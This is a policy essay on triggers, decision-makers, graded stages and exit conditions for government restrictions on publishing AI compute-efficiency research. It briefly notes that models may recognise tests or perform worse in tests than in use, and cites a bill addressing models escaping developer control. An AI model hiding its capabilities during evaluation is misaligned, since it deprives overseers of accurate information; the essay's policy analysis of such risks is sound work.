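A government could start a restriction on a fixed date, when the measured rate of progress exceeds a set value, when a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, or when a test team can reproduce that capability cheaply. Any of these triggers can restrict research for no reason or start the restriction too late to do much good.

| Trigger | How it could start too early | How it could start too late |
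|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Progress is slower than expected | Progress is faster than expected |
| Measured rate | One unusually efficient model distorts the trend | Developers hide their gains, or the data take a year to arrive |
| Capability test | The test is easier than a real attack | The model performs worse in the test than in use |
| Cost of replication | The test team is more skilled than real attackers | The team misses a method that somebody else has found |

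A date is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but it does not account for anything people learn in the meantime. In the example, if compute requirements fall threefold a year, a ban set to start in three years would begin almost five years before the group could train the system. If they fall tenfold a year, it would begin about eight months before, and if they fall sixtyfold, nearly a year after.

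A trigger based only on the measured rate at which compute requirements fall would ignore the gap between the compute a group has and the compute it needs. If requirements fall sixtyfold a year, a group that needs a billion times more compute than it has is still about five years from having enough, while at threefold a year, a group that needs only three times more is one year away. The rate is also too uncertain to support a legal decision, since whether it met a tenfold threshold could depend on which models the analyst included.

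Some companies already tie safeguards to capability tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many developers have made "if-then commitments", under which a model that reaches a defined ability must get stronger security or other protections. A model that passes such a test establishes that the danger is real. It also sets an upper limit on R, because the compute requirement cannot exceed the compute used to train that model. The warning usually comes early, since the largest developers tend to reach a capability first.

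These tests often give developers ambiguous results. The report notes that in 2025 several developers said new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. If failing to rule out danger were enough to trigger a publication ban, one might have started that year. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to set clear limits. Scher points out that models are getting better at recognising tests, and concludes that a surprising score can show only that further investigation is needed.

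The most relevant measure is the cost of replicating a dangerous capability. A government could ask a team in a secure facility to reproduce a known one using only public methods and a fixed compute budget, then repeat the exercise every year with a smaller budget. This would give an estimate of R, and of how fast it falls, for people who rely on published work. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2.2 million.

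If a team trained a model for a dangerous skill and succeeded, it would create the kind of model that the government wants to prevent. The team could instead train for a harmless skill of similar difficulty, such as designing a safe protein instead of a toxin, but then what the result shows about the dangerous skill would depend on how similar the two skills are. A failed attempt is weak evidence of safety, because the team may have overlooked something.

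Combining triggers reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Suppose a capability test and a replication test each give a false alarm 20% of the time and each miss a real danger 20% of the time, independently of each other. If a ban requires both, the chance of a false alarm drops to 4%, but the chance of missing a real danger rises to 36%. If either is enough, the chance of a false alarm is 36% and the chance of missing a real danger is 4%. A sensible rule would let either test trigger a mild measure and require both for a severe one.

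### Who should pull the trigger

A bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress in 2026 gives an example of a precise trigger. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would assess the risk, only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and federal judges in Washington would decide it.

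The bill concerns models, and its rule would not work for efficiency papers because they hardly ever create an imminent risk. A trigger for papers would have to be based on the time left instead. Truthout's criticism of the evaluators would still apply, since AI companies might be paying them. The conflict of interest could be worse with papers, because a large company might profit when its competitors cannot publish.

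Lawmakers might want the restriction to start automatically so that politicians cannot delay it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) illustrates the danger of automatic triggers with two military systems. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated, with little chance of stopping the launch once it had begun. In 2003 an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but relied on it instead.

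A publication ban leaves time for deliberation, so a test result could require a decision without settling what it should be. For example, a named minister could have 30 days after a positive test to impose the restriction or publish reasons for refusing. A minister who wanted to ignore the problem would have to do so openly, and one who suspected a false alarm could ask for a second test.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

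Barnett favours early action because governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* raises the worry that world leaders may do little until AI has caused substantial harm.

Scher and colleagues give a more specific reason not to wait: progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Suppose the requirement is falling threefold a year and a government plans to act when two years remain. The gap at that point is ninefold, and a single 7.2-fold advance would reduce it to 1.25-fold, leaving less than three months.

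Even a short delay could be valuable if people used it. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Amodei's view that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making AI systems safe. But he was talking about slowing the leading companies, which a ban on papers would slow least.

The case for waiting is that a ban does certain harm for an uncertain benefit. Universities and small companies lose access to new methods on the first day. The benefit comes years later, and only if the capability is dangerous, the restriction works and defenders use the time. Suppose k is one half, S is constant and there is a 10% chance that the ban will be needed. Starting a year earlier adds one year of delay if the ban is needed, but restricts research for another year either way. The earlier start is therefore justified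 only if the year of delay is worth more than ten times as much as the restricted research.

Someone who expects a pandemic that kills millions will easily accept the drawbacks of a ban in exchange for a year of delay, but not if they think a small group would find most of the methods anyway, because the delay would then shrink to a few weeks.

Waiting also gives a government time to learn how fast compute requirements are falling. In the example, a few replication tests could show whether it has nearly eight years or only two. Barnett would reply that the time spent learning is lost for good. He would be right if requirements fall sixtyfold a year, because one more year would use up almost half of the time left, but at threefold a year it would use up only an eighth.

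Publication cannot be undone, which is a reason to act early, but some losses from a ban could also be permanent. Nobody can later release papers that a ban discouraged researchers from writing, and researchers who have left the field may not come back. Barnett accepts that limits on algorithmic research would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks, but thinks safer development is probably worth some delay.

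The disagreement is now mostly about numbers that governments could measure but haven't. Measuring them is the one early step both sides have reason to support, because it wouldn't interfere with anyone's publications.

### A graded sequence

Governments have many options short of a ban. After the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) called for intermediate steps. For publications, governments could take such steps in the order below. The periods are illustrative, and each measure would end on its review date unless the decision-maker renewed it.

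| Stage | Begins when | What changes | Who decides | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Now | Leading developers report efficiency gains confidentially, and a test team repeats the replication test | The national AI testing agency | Every year |
| Voluntary review | A leading model passes a test for a dangerous capability | Authors can ask a panel for advice on efficiency papers | The same agency, with outside researchers on the panel | After 12 months |
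| Compulsory delay | The replication test suggests that the time left is shorter than the defences need | Papers that would make the tested capability much cheaper wait up to a year | A named minister, with appeal to a court | After 6 months |
| Prohibition | A delay is not enough, the capability test and replication test agree, and the main AI countries take part | Specified kinds of method stay unpublished | The legislature, with a court reviewing individual cases | After 12 months |

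Parts of the first stage are already under discussion. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would have companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. Such reports could give early warning that automated research was about to make g much larger. They would not show how quickly the gains reach small groups, so the replication test would still be needed.

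The panel needs a deadline, because otherwise its review could delay a paper indefinitely. New Jersey 101.5 reports that a bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful AI model before release, with a single 30-day extension. The same limits would suit the panel's review of papers.

The stages should depend on the evidence, and a government should be able to skip some of them. If compute requirements fell tenfold each year, a government that spent a year on each of the first three stages would have about eight months left when it reached prohibition. Skipping stages makes mistakes more likely, which is a reason to review emergency measures sooner.

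In the United States, the last two stages would also need proof of grave and imminent danger to survive in court. A replication test could provide part of this proof by showing what a small cluster can do with public methods, but the government would still have to connect the particular paper to the danger.

Scher and colleagues also describe a hypothetical staged path to a treaty. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and shared information, then notify each other of large training runs, test ways to verify limits, and finally bring the full treaty into force. The pace would depend on trust between the two governments, not on test results or the amount of time remaining, so the treaty could take effect long before or long after a publication restriction would be useful.

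### Ending a restriction

Once a restriction exists, a government will mostly face pressure to keep it, because an official who lifts it will get the blame for any later attack. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would make a restriction even harder to end. The treaty would last indefinitely, and every member of its executive council would have to agree to any amendment. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

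The draft provides for a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say this interval may need to be shorter. If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, it can drop 27-fold between conferences, and if it falls tenfold each year, it can drop a thousandfold. A restriction on papers would need a review at least once a year.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their treaty's limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. These conditions suit a halt to superintelligence. A ban meant to keep one dangerous capability from small groups could end much sooner, for any of these reasons:

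- The defences are ready.
- Further tests show that the capability is less dangerous than people thought, or needs far more compute.
- Somebody has released open weights with the same capability, so the group no longer needs to train a model.
- Researchers outside the participating countries have published equivalent methods.
- The ban isn't slowing the spread.

Regulators could check the last of these by running the replication test twice, once with public methods only and once with everything developers have reported in confidence. If the requirement falls tenfold in a year with the confidential methods and 3.2-fold with the public ones, k is about one half and the ban may be working. If both fall tenfold, the public is learning the methods anyway and the restriction burdens only law-abiding researchers.

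Releasing all the withheld papers at once could cause the same sudden fall in small groups' compute requirements as a collapse of the ban. After three years at these rates, the papers together would reduce compute requirements about 32-fold. Releasing them over another three years would spread that out to about 3.2-fold a year, in addition to any new progress that reached the public. A government could first release the methods that bring no benefit on small clusters, so that universities and companies with more hardware would regain access to them soonest. If the ban ended because it had failed or because the capability was harmless, the government could release everything at once.
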